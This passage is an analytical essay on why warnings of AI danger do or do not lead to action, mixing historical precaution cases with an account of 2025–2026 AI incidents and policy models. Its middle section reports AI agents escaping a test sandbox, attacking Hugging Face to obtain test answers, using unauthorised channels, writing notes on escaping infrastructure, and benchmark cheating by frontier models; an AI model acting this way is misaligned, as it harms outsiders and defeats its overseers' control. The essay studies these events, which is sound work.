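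Someone who raised a false alarm can say the same. Researchers can sometimes tell the difference by studying the cause of the danger directly. Atmospheric scientists confirmed that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer before it collapsed. Researchers can also sometimes run an AI model with its safeguards switched off and see what it would have done. They cannot do this with a system that nobody built, so people who persuade the world not to build superintelligent AI may never prove that they were right.

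### Near misses and voters

A near miss is an event that luck or a last safeguard kept from becoming a disaster. In a 2008 *Management Science* paper, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people often learn the wrong lesson from near misses, which should be ideal warnings because people can learn from them without suffering the damage.

In one of their experiments, participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. His decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and higher than the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on through a dust storm that might wreck it. Those who learned that the rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to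 take the risk, because it felt smaller.

Survival can be evidence of safety only when people don't already know the odds. The shuttle's record was weak evidence of this kind. If each storm is known to have a 40% chance of wrecking the rover, the next one will be as dangerous as the first, however many the rover has survived.

In later work with Matthew Cronin on hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling, Dillon and Tinsley found that people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Reports of the same AI incident could therefore reassure or alarm people, depending on whether the reports stress that the last safeguard held or that all the others failed.

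Politicians have an electoral incentive to neglect warnings. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. Yet the researchers estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage.

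The study is observational, so other differences between counties could explain part of the pattern. It also does not show why voters ignored preparedness. Better publicity might help if they had never heard about the spending, but not if they had heard and did not care. In either case, the incentives to prepare are probably worse for an existential risk. Floods and hurricanes recur, so voters have some chance to notice that well-prepared places suffer less. They would have no chance to make that comparison after an AI catastrophe that caused human extinction.

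### Acting before the harm and after it

Even so, people have sometimes acted on a warning before many others got hurt. The cases below vary widely in how long this took.

| Hazard | Early warning | Main responses | Harm to people before the main responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1971–73 | Voluntary pause, 1974; US guidelines, 1976 | None known |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 1974 | US ban on most uses in sprays, 1978; Montreal treaty, 1987 | Little that anyone could trace to them |
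| Untested medicines in the US | Reform bill, 1933 | Safety law, 1938 | More than 100 deaths from one product |
| Thalidomide | About 1960 | Stricter US drug law, 1962 | Thousands of children with birth defects, mostly outside the US |
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898 | Dust rules, 1931; full ban, 1999 | Many thousands of deaths before the ban |
| Cigarettes in the US | 1950 | Warning labels, 1966; full federal regulation, 2009 | Millions of deaths before full regulation |

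Recombinant DNA is the clearest case of early action. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. One of them, Paul Berg, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, while acknowledging that nobody had demonstrated the potential danger. At a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February, scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as researchers came to think the experiments were safer than they had feared.

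The ozone treaty came after visible damage to the ozone layer but before widespread injury to people. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The US banned most CFC sprays four years later. International action was slow until 1985, when British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had thinned dramatically. In September 1987, while scientists were still establishing what had caused the Antarctic hole, governments agreed in Montreal to halve production of the main CFCs. They also agreed to review the limits as the science improved, and in 1990 they replaced the cut with a full phase-out.

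By contrast, asbestos and tobacco harmed people for decades while the evidence grew. A British factory inspector described the dangers of asbestos dust in 1898. In 1930, a government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers it covered. Britain introduced dust rules a year later, but the industry kept growing. Major studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but American cigarette packets carried no health warning until 1966, and the Food and Drug Administration gained broad authority over tobacco only in 2009.

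How much people had to give up, and who those people were, explain the difference better than the strength of the evidence does. The case against cigarettes in 1964, when the US Surgeon General declared that smoking causes lung cancer, was much stronger than the case against recombinant DNA in 1974. But the biologists who raised the alarm about recombinant DNA were asking only themselves and their colleagues to wait, most of them depended on public funding, and no large industry yet relied on the technique. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the biggest, DuPont, supported international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes. This also fits the principle Dupuy cites, since it is easier to admit a danger when a solution is at hand. Cigarette companies had no safe substitute to sell, so they spent heavily on casting doubt on the science.

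The speed and visibility of the harm mattered too. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, without testing it for safety. It killed more than 100 people within weeks, many of them children. A drug bill had been stalled in Congress since 1933, but in 1938 Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Asbestos killed far more people, but usually decades after they had breathed in the dust, when it was harder to connect an illness to a workplace.

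Thalidomide shows how one disaster can help contain another. The 1938 law let the FDA hold up this sedative, and its reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve it without better evidence of safety, so the US escaped most of the birth defects that the drug caused elsewhere. The public outcry still pushed Congress to pass a stricter law in 1962, which required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Thalidomide's problem was its safety, not its effectiveness, but Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was available when the scandal broke.

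These laws count against another of Yudkowsky's claims, the "law of continued failure", which holds that institutions incompetent enough to ignore a serious danger will not suddenly respond well to the next sign of it. Congress ignored the dangers of untested medicines for years, then acted quickly and well. But it took deaths to make Congress act, and someone had to have already written a bill.

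Frontier AI resembles recombinant DNA in that a small number of organisations could agree to stop, and tobacco in the amount of money at stake. The tobacco comparison seems more worrying now than it would have ten years ago, when AI companies earned much less from the technology they were warning about. But a few famous cases cannot show which of these factors matters most, especially since people remember such cases because they turned out dramatically well or badly.

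### Counting false alarms

A list of ignored warnings makes early action look wise partly because it leaves out the warnings that people were right to ignore. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined the complaint that precaution leads governments to regulate dangers that are not real. In work they published with a colleague and later updated for the European Environment Agency, they searched the literature and interviewed experts to find alleged false alarms. They found 88 and judged that only four were in fact false alarms.

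One false alarm was the American response to swine flu in 1976. After an outbreak at an army base killed a soldier, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came, and the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disorder in some of them. The other three were over irradiated food, a fungal disease of maize, and saccharin, an artificial sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats. In many of the remaining 84 cases, Hansen and Tickner thought that the risk was real or that scientists had not settled the matter. In others, governments had never regulated the supposed danger, or the dispute was about whether a precaution had created new risks.

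The four false alarms found among the 88 cases, about 5%, don't show how often warnings are false, because the 88 are only the cases that critics and experts happened to name. To estimate how often precaution is mistaken, researchers would need a full list of precautionary measures, including obscure ones that nobody complained about. To estimate how often warnings are mistaken, they would also need the warnings that governments ignored, most of which nobody remembers.

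The sorting is also open to dispute. Hansen and Tickner support precaution, and they did not count a case as a false alarm while the science was unsettled. This is a fair way to count proven false alarms, but some unsettled cases will probably turn out to be false alarms too. Even recombinant DNA could arguably count as one. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later decided the alarm had been a mistake. Others think the caution was reasonable given what biologists knew, and that it helped them keep the public's trust.

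The count refutes the claim that regulators constantly respond to imaginary dangers, at least for the examples usually cited. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because most of the cases concerned chemicals, food or disease, where scientists could eventually test whether the danger was real.

### Caution without an alarm

Grace agrees with Yudkowsky that social pressure can make people too slow to react. But she doubts that fire alarms, in his sense, have ever been how people escape danger, even from fires. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, participants who sat among actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do.

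A Polish experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition*, researchers stopped a bus in a tunnel and surrounded it with artificial smoke. The passengers knew they were in an evacuation experiment but did not expect the smoke. When a siren started at 13 seconds, they all became alarmed but stayed seated. The first nine got up at 27 seconds, after a recorded voice had told them to go to the nearest exit, and the next few got up 23 seconds later. Everyone must have noticed the siren, but the passengers seem to have lacked an instruction, or perhaps someone to go first.

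Grace thinks that concern normally spreads gradually. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another sniffs and frowns, and a third goes to look. Each step makes the next less embarrassing, so a group can become much more worried without a moment when everyone knows that everyone else knows. She sees the same "normal dance of accumulating evidence and escalating discussion" in the responses to climate change, the ozone hole, recombinant DNA and Covid. In her view, fear of looking foolish slows this process but does not stop it. She therefore thinks people should watch the evidence as it changes and correct for the pressure to look relaxed, and she rejects the idea that they must either act before they are convinced or wait for an alarm that will never ring.

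She is unsure whether groups react too little on average. Three people together may stay calm because they have pooled their impressions, and a person alone may be too easily alarmed. Many public fears also have little evidence behind them, which is odd if people are so ashamed of being afraid. She explains this by suggesting that a fear can become associated with one political side, whose members then feel pressure to express it while their opponents feel pressure to scoff at it. This happened with climate change and Covid and could easily happen with AI.

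Her conclusion goes further than her historical evidence supports. She admits that she researched the ozone case only briefly, and she treats a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences as the closest thing to a fire alarm. The 1985 discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole seems a better candidate, although governments had already begun negotiating. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA also worked a little like a fire alarm, since it showed every biologist in the field that prominent colleagues were worried. Concern had grown gradually until then, but Berg and his co-signatories still had to turn it into a public request.

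A reader of Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* made a related objection in a comment. The reader argued that fire alarms may well be rare for most risks, but that this is bad news because people then lack a way to create common knowledge when they need it. Grace partly anticipates this when she notes that people install fire alarms and decide in advance what everyone should do when they ring. The people who write these rules are usually far from any fire and have no reason to worry about looking scared, so she suggests setting policies for other dangers in the same way.

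Her examples show that the response to AI could still succeed without a fire alarm. They are less reassuring about how quickly people would respond. The Montreal treaty came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, and the ozone layer was thinning slowly enough to allow that delay.

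## How AI incidents become recognised warnings

An AI incident can change policy only if someone detects it, someone who knows about it discloses it, and investigators trace it to an AI system. People must then see it as a sign of a larger danger, and governments must respond with binding rules for developers.

Outsiders don't know how many AI incidents have gone undetected or undisclosed. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that an OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. It also cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who points out that companies face more pressure to disclose an incident that harms outsiders than one that stays within their own systems. Publicly known incidents are therefore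 a skewed sample.

### Where four incidents stopped

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign, and that the AI had done 80–90% of the work. The story made front pages, but according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, the urgency was gone within a month. Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. Because people had directed the campaign, it was easy to see as ordinary espionage done faster.

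Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and electoral authorities. According to the essay, AI did about 75% of the work, and the attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including some about domestic violence victims. This was probably the worst of the four incidents for ordinary people, but it got very little attention. Anthropic issued no dedicated alert, and the details came from lesser-known security firms.

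The third incident happened in a test. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it disclosed, deep in a 244-page technical document, that the model had broken out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from other systems. The model had then posted on public web pages without being told to. The essay describes this as very similar to what happened in July, but it was a weaker warning than the essay suggests. As Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien (2026) point out in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a simulated user had told the model to escape, and the model did not go on to attack anyone else's systems.

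The July break-in also began as a test, in which OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. The models had reduced safeguards and, OpenAI thought, no direct internet access. Covino and colleagues date the agents' escape to around 9 July. From 11 to 13 July, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they had inferred that they could find the test answers there. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July, and on 21 July it acknowledged that the agents were its own.

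OpenAI therefore took nine or ten days to notice that its agents had escaped, and the victim had gone public by then. If the agents had picked a target with weaker monitoring, the incident might have ended before anyone detected it.

| Incident | What the AI did | Who made it public | How far it got by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | Most of the work, under human direction | Anthropic | Brief alarm and one shared congressional hearing |
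| Intrusions into Mexican agencies, December 2025 to February 2026 | About three-quarters of the work, for a human attacker | Security firms | Traced to AI, but rarely read as a sign of a larger danger |
| Sandbox escape, reported April 2026 | Escaped on a simulated user's instruction | Anthropic, in a long technical document | Disclosed, but the escape itself drew little notice |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Chose the target and carried out the attack without human direction | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Widely read as a warning, but no new federal law |

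### Why the July break-in got through

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the July incident was taken seriously partly because the laboratories stressed its importance. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" from the start, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it marked an important moment for AI safety. On 3 August, fifteen Republican state attorneys general also used the word "unprecedented". By contrast, on 1 July the security firm Sysdig described what may have been the first fully automated ransomware attacker, but no leading laboratory drew attention to it and only a few specialist outlets covered it.

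Emphasis from an AI laboratory is evidently not enough to make an incident a recognised warning. Anthropic published a dedicated report on the November espionage campaign, and it was widely covered, yet little followed.

Hugging Face announced the attack five days before OpenAI came forward. That interval offers a closer test, because the public knew about the attack but not who was behind it. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) already described the attack as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. The day after OpenAI came forward, members of Congress were demanding new rules.

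That seems to favour the essay's explanation, but OpenAI's statement also contained new facts. Until then, readers could assume that a criminal had directed the agent to attack Hugging Face. They then learned that nobody had ordered the attack, that one of the models was unreleased, and that a famous American company was responsible. Because the emphasis and the new facts arrived together, the timing doesn't show which had what effect.

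Knowing which company was involved probably mattered more. Once OpenAI had identified itself, members of Congress could summon its chief executive, Sam Altman, and state attorneys general could demand its records. After the Mexican intrusions, the victims were foreign and American politicians had no obvious company to question.

Earlier events had also prepared officials. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge says in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) that the break-in might not have prompted regulation by itself, but that it came only months after Mythos had alarmed officials. Policymakers had reacted to that model's ability to find weaknesses in software, and its escape from a sandbox seems to have played little part.

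### What kind of warning it was

CNAS and many safety researchers read the break-in as a warning about loss of control, because OpenAI's agents pursued a high score in a way that nobody intended and harmed an outsider. Evidence that cheating is common supports this reading. CNAS cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which found that at least one in six of frontier models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested cheated or tried to. The July break-in looks like an extreme case of a tendency that researchers had already seen in many settings. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, says that AI developers had long expected such an incident and still do not know how to prevent one.

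Others see an ordinary security failure. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards, asked them to hack, and put them in a sandbox that failed to contain them. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, law professor Klonick (2026) quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick agrees that the evidence shows a company cutting corners. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly tells security staff that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were not.

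These two readings mostly answer different questions. A weak sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked a company to get the answers to problems they were supposed to solve. A tendency to cheat would have done Hugging Face no harm if the sandbox had contained the agents. Klonick's summary, that someone left the door open, seems too simple if the agents found a previously unknown flaw, as OpenAI reported.

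Klonick also thinks that OpenAI turned its apology into an advertisement. She calls this "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that helps to sell a company's product by accepting the company's grandest claims about it. OpenAI spoke of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" (quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*) while preparing to go public. It also added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, seemed more impressed than angry, and called it "quite mind-blowing" that the agents had done this by themselves.

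Reading OpenAI's account as advertising explains some of its wording, but not the break-in itself. Klonick does not claim that OpenAI staged it, and Hugging Face had reported it first. The publicity also risked putting off customers. Jake Williams, a security researcher at IANS Research, asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again if its own laboratory had failed to control its models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gave a less flattering account, in which the agents had communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised part of the company's own research infrastructure. OpenAI had also engaged outside reviewers, including METR and Redwood Research.

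How people interpret the incident still affects which rules they ask for. Klonick worries that talk of an all-powerful machine leads Congress towards requiring a "kill switch", which would let companies shut their systems down, and away from audits and liability. The timing supports her concern, because OpenAI did not find out that its agents had escaped until days after the attack was over, so it would have had no reason to use a switch in time.

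Some missing facts would help to settle how alarming the incident was. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists questions that the researcher Stephen Casper raised soon after OpenAI's disclosure: how strong the sandbox was, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how hard it was to stop them. The break-in is stronger evidence of how agents behave in normal use if their instructions were ordinary than if the instructions pushed them to score well by any means.

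The incident made it very hard to deny that AI agents can escape containment and attack an outsider without anyone telling them to. It did not show that extinction is likely. The agents were trying to find test answers, they reached a limited set of internal data and credentials, and Hugging Face stopped them. An argument that extinction is likely needs further premises, such as that future systems will have aims that conflict with human survival and that people will be unable to stop them even when much more is at stake.

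People who think extinction is unlikely could also have expected agents to cheat and a sandbox to fail, so the break-in does little to show whether they are right. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, went well beyond the evidence when he said the break-in demonstrated the threat of superintelligent AI. He used it to renew his call for an international ban on developing such systems.

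### What governments did

On 22 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. They had probably started writing it before the scandal broke, and Moran had introduced a separate bill on incident reporting on 25 June, about two weeks before the escape. Kefauver's drug bill was likewise already available when scandal broke in 1962.

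On 3 August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing, and the fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve all data relevant to the incident. The attorneys general cited reports of earlier "red flags" inside the company. In one case, an agent had written notes for its successors on how to get out of OpenAI's infrastructure. These letters could lead to investigations, but they created no new rules for the industry.

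The federal government had acted more forcefully in June, before the break-in. According to Kahn and Forlini, the Trump administration had arrived determined to leave the industry alone but changed its approach after Mythos appeared. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting laboratories to give the government access to their models 30 days before release. The order explicitly stated that it should not be read as a mandatory licensing scheme.

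Later that week, however, the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards, after Amazon found a way around those safeguards. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own employees. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened Fable's protections. At the government's request, OpenAI also held back the wider release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models later involved in the break-in.

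The administration forced a developer to withdraw two models because of what they could do, before any catastrophe. This is a partial counterexample to the claim that governments act only after someone gets hurt. But the administration used an existing power against one company for two weeks, rather than setting a general rule for the industry. Klonick also cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that using export controls as a kill switch raises serious due-process problems.

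California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on reporting AI incidents, but Arnold and Llerena conclude that these laws arguably did not require OpenAI to disclose the break-in in July.

In September, the proposals became more ambitious. *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports a bipartisan push in the House for urgent regulation, led by Representative Don Beyer. A week later, lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The same month, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord on AI regulation. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (AP, 2026) describes its main measures as voluntary internal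 and external safety audits.

Nearly five months after the escape, the break-in had led to many proposals and one voluntary agreement, but no federal statute. As of 4 December, Congress had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, according to AP. The leading proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, and mandatory incident reporting. Lawmakers also had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones.

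### What voters wanted

Public opinion was ahead of Congress. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. In an NBC exit poll at the November elections, cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate. Republicans lost at least seven Senate seats, according to an Associated Press count cited by Franzen (2026) in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Some politicians came close to treating this as a verdict on rogue AI. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", as quoted in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

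However, the AI issue that mattered most in the campaign seems to have been data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says opposition to them shaped key races. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), exit pollsters found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important issue. Earlier CBS polling had linked scepticism about data centres to their perceived effects on the environment and resources. Voters can object to a nearby data centre without having any view on whether AI agents will escape human control.

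The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) describes local data-centre measures as the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot. Voters passed most of the proposed restrictions, but 21 of these were in Ohio, and some only required approval for new sites or changed zoning rules. Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban on data centres, but it is right that such votes are weak evidence about national AI policy.

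The results of election spending are also inconclusive. Public First, a group that favours stricter regulation and has funding from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future, which prefers light regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Leading the Future had the higher win rate, but many of its candidates ran in safe seats, often without much of a record on AI. Public First could point to the election of Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written major state AI laws in California and Colorado.

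The election changed who controls Congress, but it showed less clearly what voters want done about AI. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a group concerned with existential risk, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives. If Trump vetoed an AI bill and every Democrat voted to override him, supporters would still need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin thinks strong rules do not yet have that much support, though incident reporting and whistleblower protections might.

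He thinks the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, did the most to persuade Congress to act. He offers no measurement of this, and as an advocate of slowing down AI, he has reason to see it that way. But the letters and bills that followed within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure make his claim about the break-in plausible.

### How a warning can speed up a race

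Even if everyone recognises a warning, developers may not slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a mathematical model of two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π, the system is safe and yields a prize worth V, of which the loser gets a share S. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each of them D, whoever caused it. Their expected payoffs are:

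- first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- second: SπV − (1 − π)D

Each rival deploys as soon as it expects to gain more from going first than from going second. The expected harm from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in either case, so it cancels out. The rivals therefore deploy once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything. The rivals will deploy once the prize is worth more than 12.5. If a catastrophe would cost each of them 100, deploying has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because the rivals deploy there even though they expect to lose. Now suppose a warning shot convinces them that a catastrophe would cost each of them 400. The prize would have to exceed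 112.5 to justify the risk, but they still deploy once it exceeds 12.5.

A warning can speed up deployment if each developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's, because the worse the possible disaster, the more reason each has to prevent the other from going first. If a developer gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 78%, and the loss from a catastrophe would be 100, it deploys once the prize exceeds 10. If the loss would be 400, it deploys once the prize exceeds 2.5.

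Tan's conclusion depends on his assumption that a warning shot makes a catastrophe look more damaging, but the July break-in seems more likely to have made one look more probable. If both developers lowered their estimate of safety from 80% to 50%, the basic threshold in his model would rise from 12.5 to 20, because an unsafe system is less likely to win the prize. A developer that blamed the incident only on its rival's carelessness might still speed up. Anthropic had less excuse for doing so after it checked its own records and found three similar incidents.

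The model also assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. In a 2025 RAND study that Tan cites, however, Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from an unsafe system outweighs the advantage of going first. A warning that made the danger look larger could then help. Tan replies that they model the choice before a race begins, whereas the rivals in his model are already racing. His model is the better guide if neither side can trust or verify the other's restraint.

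Responses to the July attack show signs of the competitive pressure he describes. During the attack, American models refused some of Hugging Face's defensive requests because they resembled hacking attempts, so the company turned to a Chinese model. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University concluded that the US should support open models that can compete with China's, and Delangue wanted open models without restrictions. Their argument about defence is reasonable, but it shows that people can take the same incident as a reason to build more capable AI.

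Tan thinks a warning shot will slow the race only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. If the loser kept 30% of the prize, the threshold in the first example would rise from 12.5 to about 31. If the first to deploy, and nobody else, had to pay a penalty of 100 for an unsafe system, it would rise to 37.5. Full correction would require a penalty of twice D. Tan admits that nobody could pay this for a global catastrophe, but a smaller penalty would still delay deployment.

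Governments would have to design such measures before the next shock or in a hurry after it. Wiblin expects that a severe enough incident would make the public furious and bring in legislators who know much less about AI. Some might want to punish AI companies whether or not this made anyone safer. He therefore urges people to draft good legislation now, while they still have time to think.

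## When acting early is better than waiting

Drafting a law that nobody needs yet costs little, but slowing down AI development could be very expensive, and the expense would be wasted if the danger was never real. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates what the choice between acting and waiting depends on.

### The price of waiting

Suppose governments can remove a danger now at a cost of c. The danger is real with probability p. If it is real and they wait, a usable warning comes in time with probability q, and they can still deal with the danger at a cost of k. Without such a warning, they suffer a loss of L. On average, waiting costs:

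p[qk + (1 − q)L]

If c is 1, k is 3, L is 1,000 and p is 1%, the expected loss from waiting is 10 − 9.97q, which is less than c only if q is above about 0.90. In this example, even someone who is 99% sure the danger is imaginary should act early, unless they are also about 90% sure that a real danger would give a usable warning.

A 90% chance that a warning gets through (q = 0.90) is hard to achieve, because the warning has to survive all five steps between the detection of an incident and a government's response. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a warning gets through only 59% of the time. For q to reach 0.90, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

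Raising the cost of late action, k, from 3 to 30 would raise the threshold for q only from 0.90 to 0.93. The cost of early action matters much more. If that cost were 5 instead of 1, waiting would be better once q passed 0.50, and if it were 10, waiting would be better even with almost no chance of a warning.

The calculation so far unrealistically assumes that early action works perfectly. Suppose instead that it removes only a share r of the loss, and that governments that act early do nothing more if a warning comes. Acting early then costs 1 + 10(1 − r) on average. If q is 0.5, waiting costs about 5, so early measures must remove about 60% of the loss to be worthwhile. If governments can still respond to a warning after acting early, the measures need to remove only 20%. Early measures are therefore much easier to justify if they don't use up the money and political support needed for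 a second response.

An argument for early action must show both that a warning may come too late and that the measures available now would remove enough of the danger. Governments can also try to make a timely warning more likely. In this example, raising that probability, q, by ten percentage points reduces the expected loss from waiting by about 1, which equals the upfront cost of early action.

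### Irreversible choices

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that it can be worth giving up some benefit to avoid an irreversible choice when better information is expected. They were writing about environmental decisions, such as whether to build on wild land.

Suppose a dam would bring a net gain of 10 if the valley it floods is ordinary and a net loss of 8 if the valley is irreplaceable, and the two cases are equally likely. Building now is worth 1 on average. If a survey next year will show which kind of valley it is, waiting is worth 5 on average, because the builders can go ahead in the good case and stop in the bad one. They should wait unless a year's delay would lose them more than 4. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Henry pointed out that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their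 averages ignore this value, and so make irreversible choices too often.

Waiting on the dam means not building it, whereas waiting on AI policy usually means letting companies carry on building. Option value therefore favours early restraint on AI if nobody can undo the release of a dangerous system. However, laws can also be hard to undo, and a government that expects to learn more soon has some reason to delay a law it could not easily repeal. People can eventually repeal a bad law but cannot reverse an extinction, although the law would impose certain costs to prevent an extinction that might never have happened anyway.

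David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The evidence dilemma is mainly that evidence comes late, and Collingridge's "dilemma of control" adds that acting on it gets harder in the meantime. In the model, k would rise towards L while governments waited.

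Collingridge recommended choices that people could correct cheaply if the choices proved mistaken, not early government control of every new technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, gives similar advice. Market pressure and scientists' desire to beat established benchmarks can concentrate research on a few kinds of AI, so there may be no developed alternative by the time a harm appears. Gans cites research on nuclear power, where military needs drove early design choices that persisted and made the technology less safe and efficient. He suggests public funding for kinds of AI that companies currently neglect, an early action that is unlikely to prevent useful work.

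### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Delay has option value only if people learn something in the meantime, and economists disagree about how they would learn whether AI is dangerous.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy that can switch, one sector at a time, to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. In its numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology by then cannot switch back. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly. If its productivity grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old technology's, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the advantage is 1.8 points, it should take almost 60.

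In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly, partly because they assume that the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's power. Faster growth also makes future output matter more relative to present output, so a short delay makes less difference to the total. Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly, because they would bear only part of the damage.

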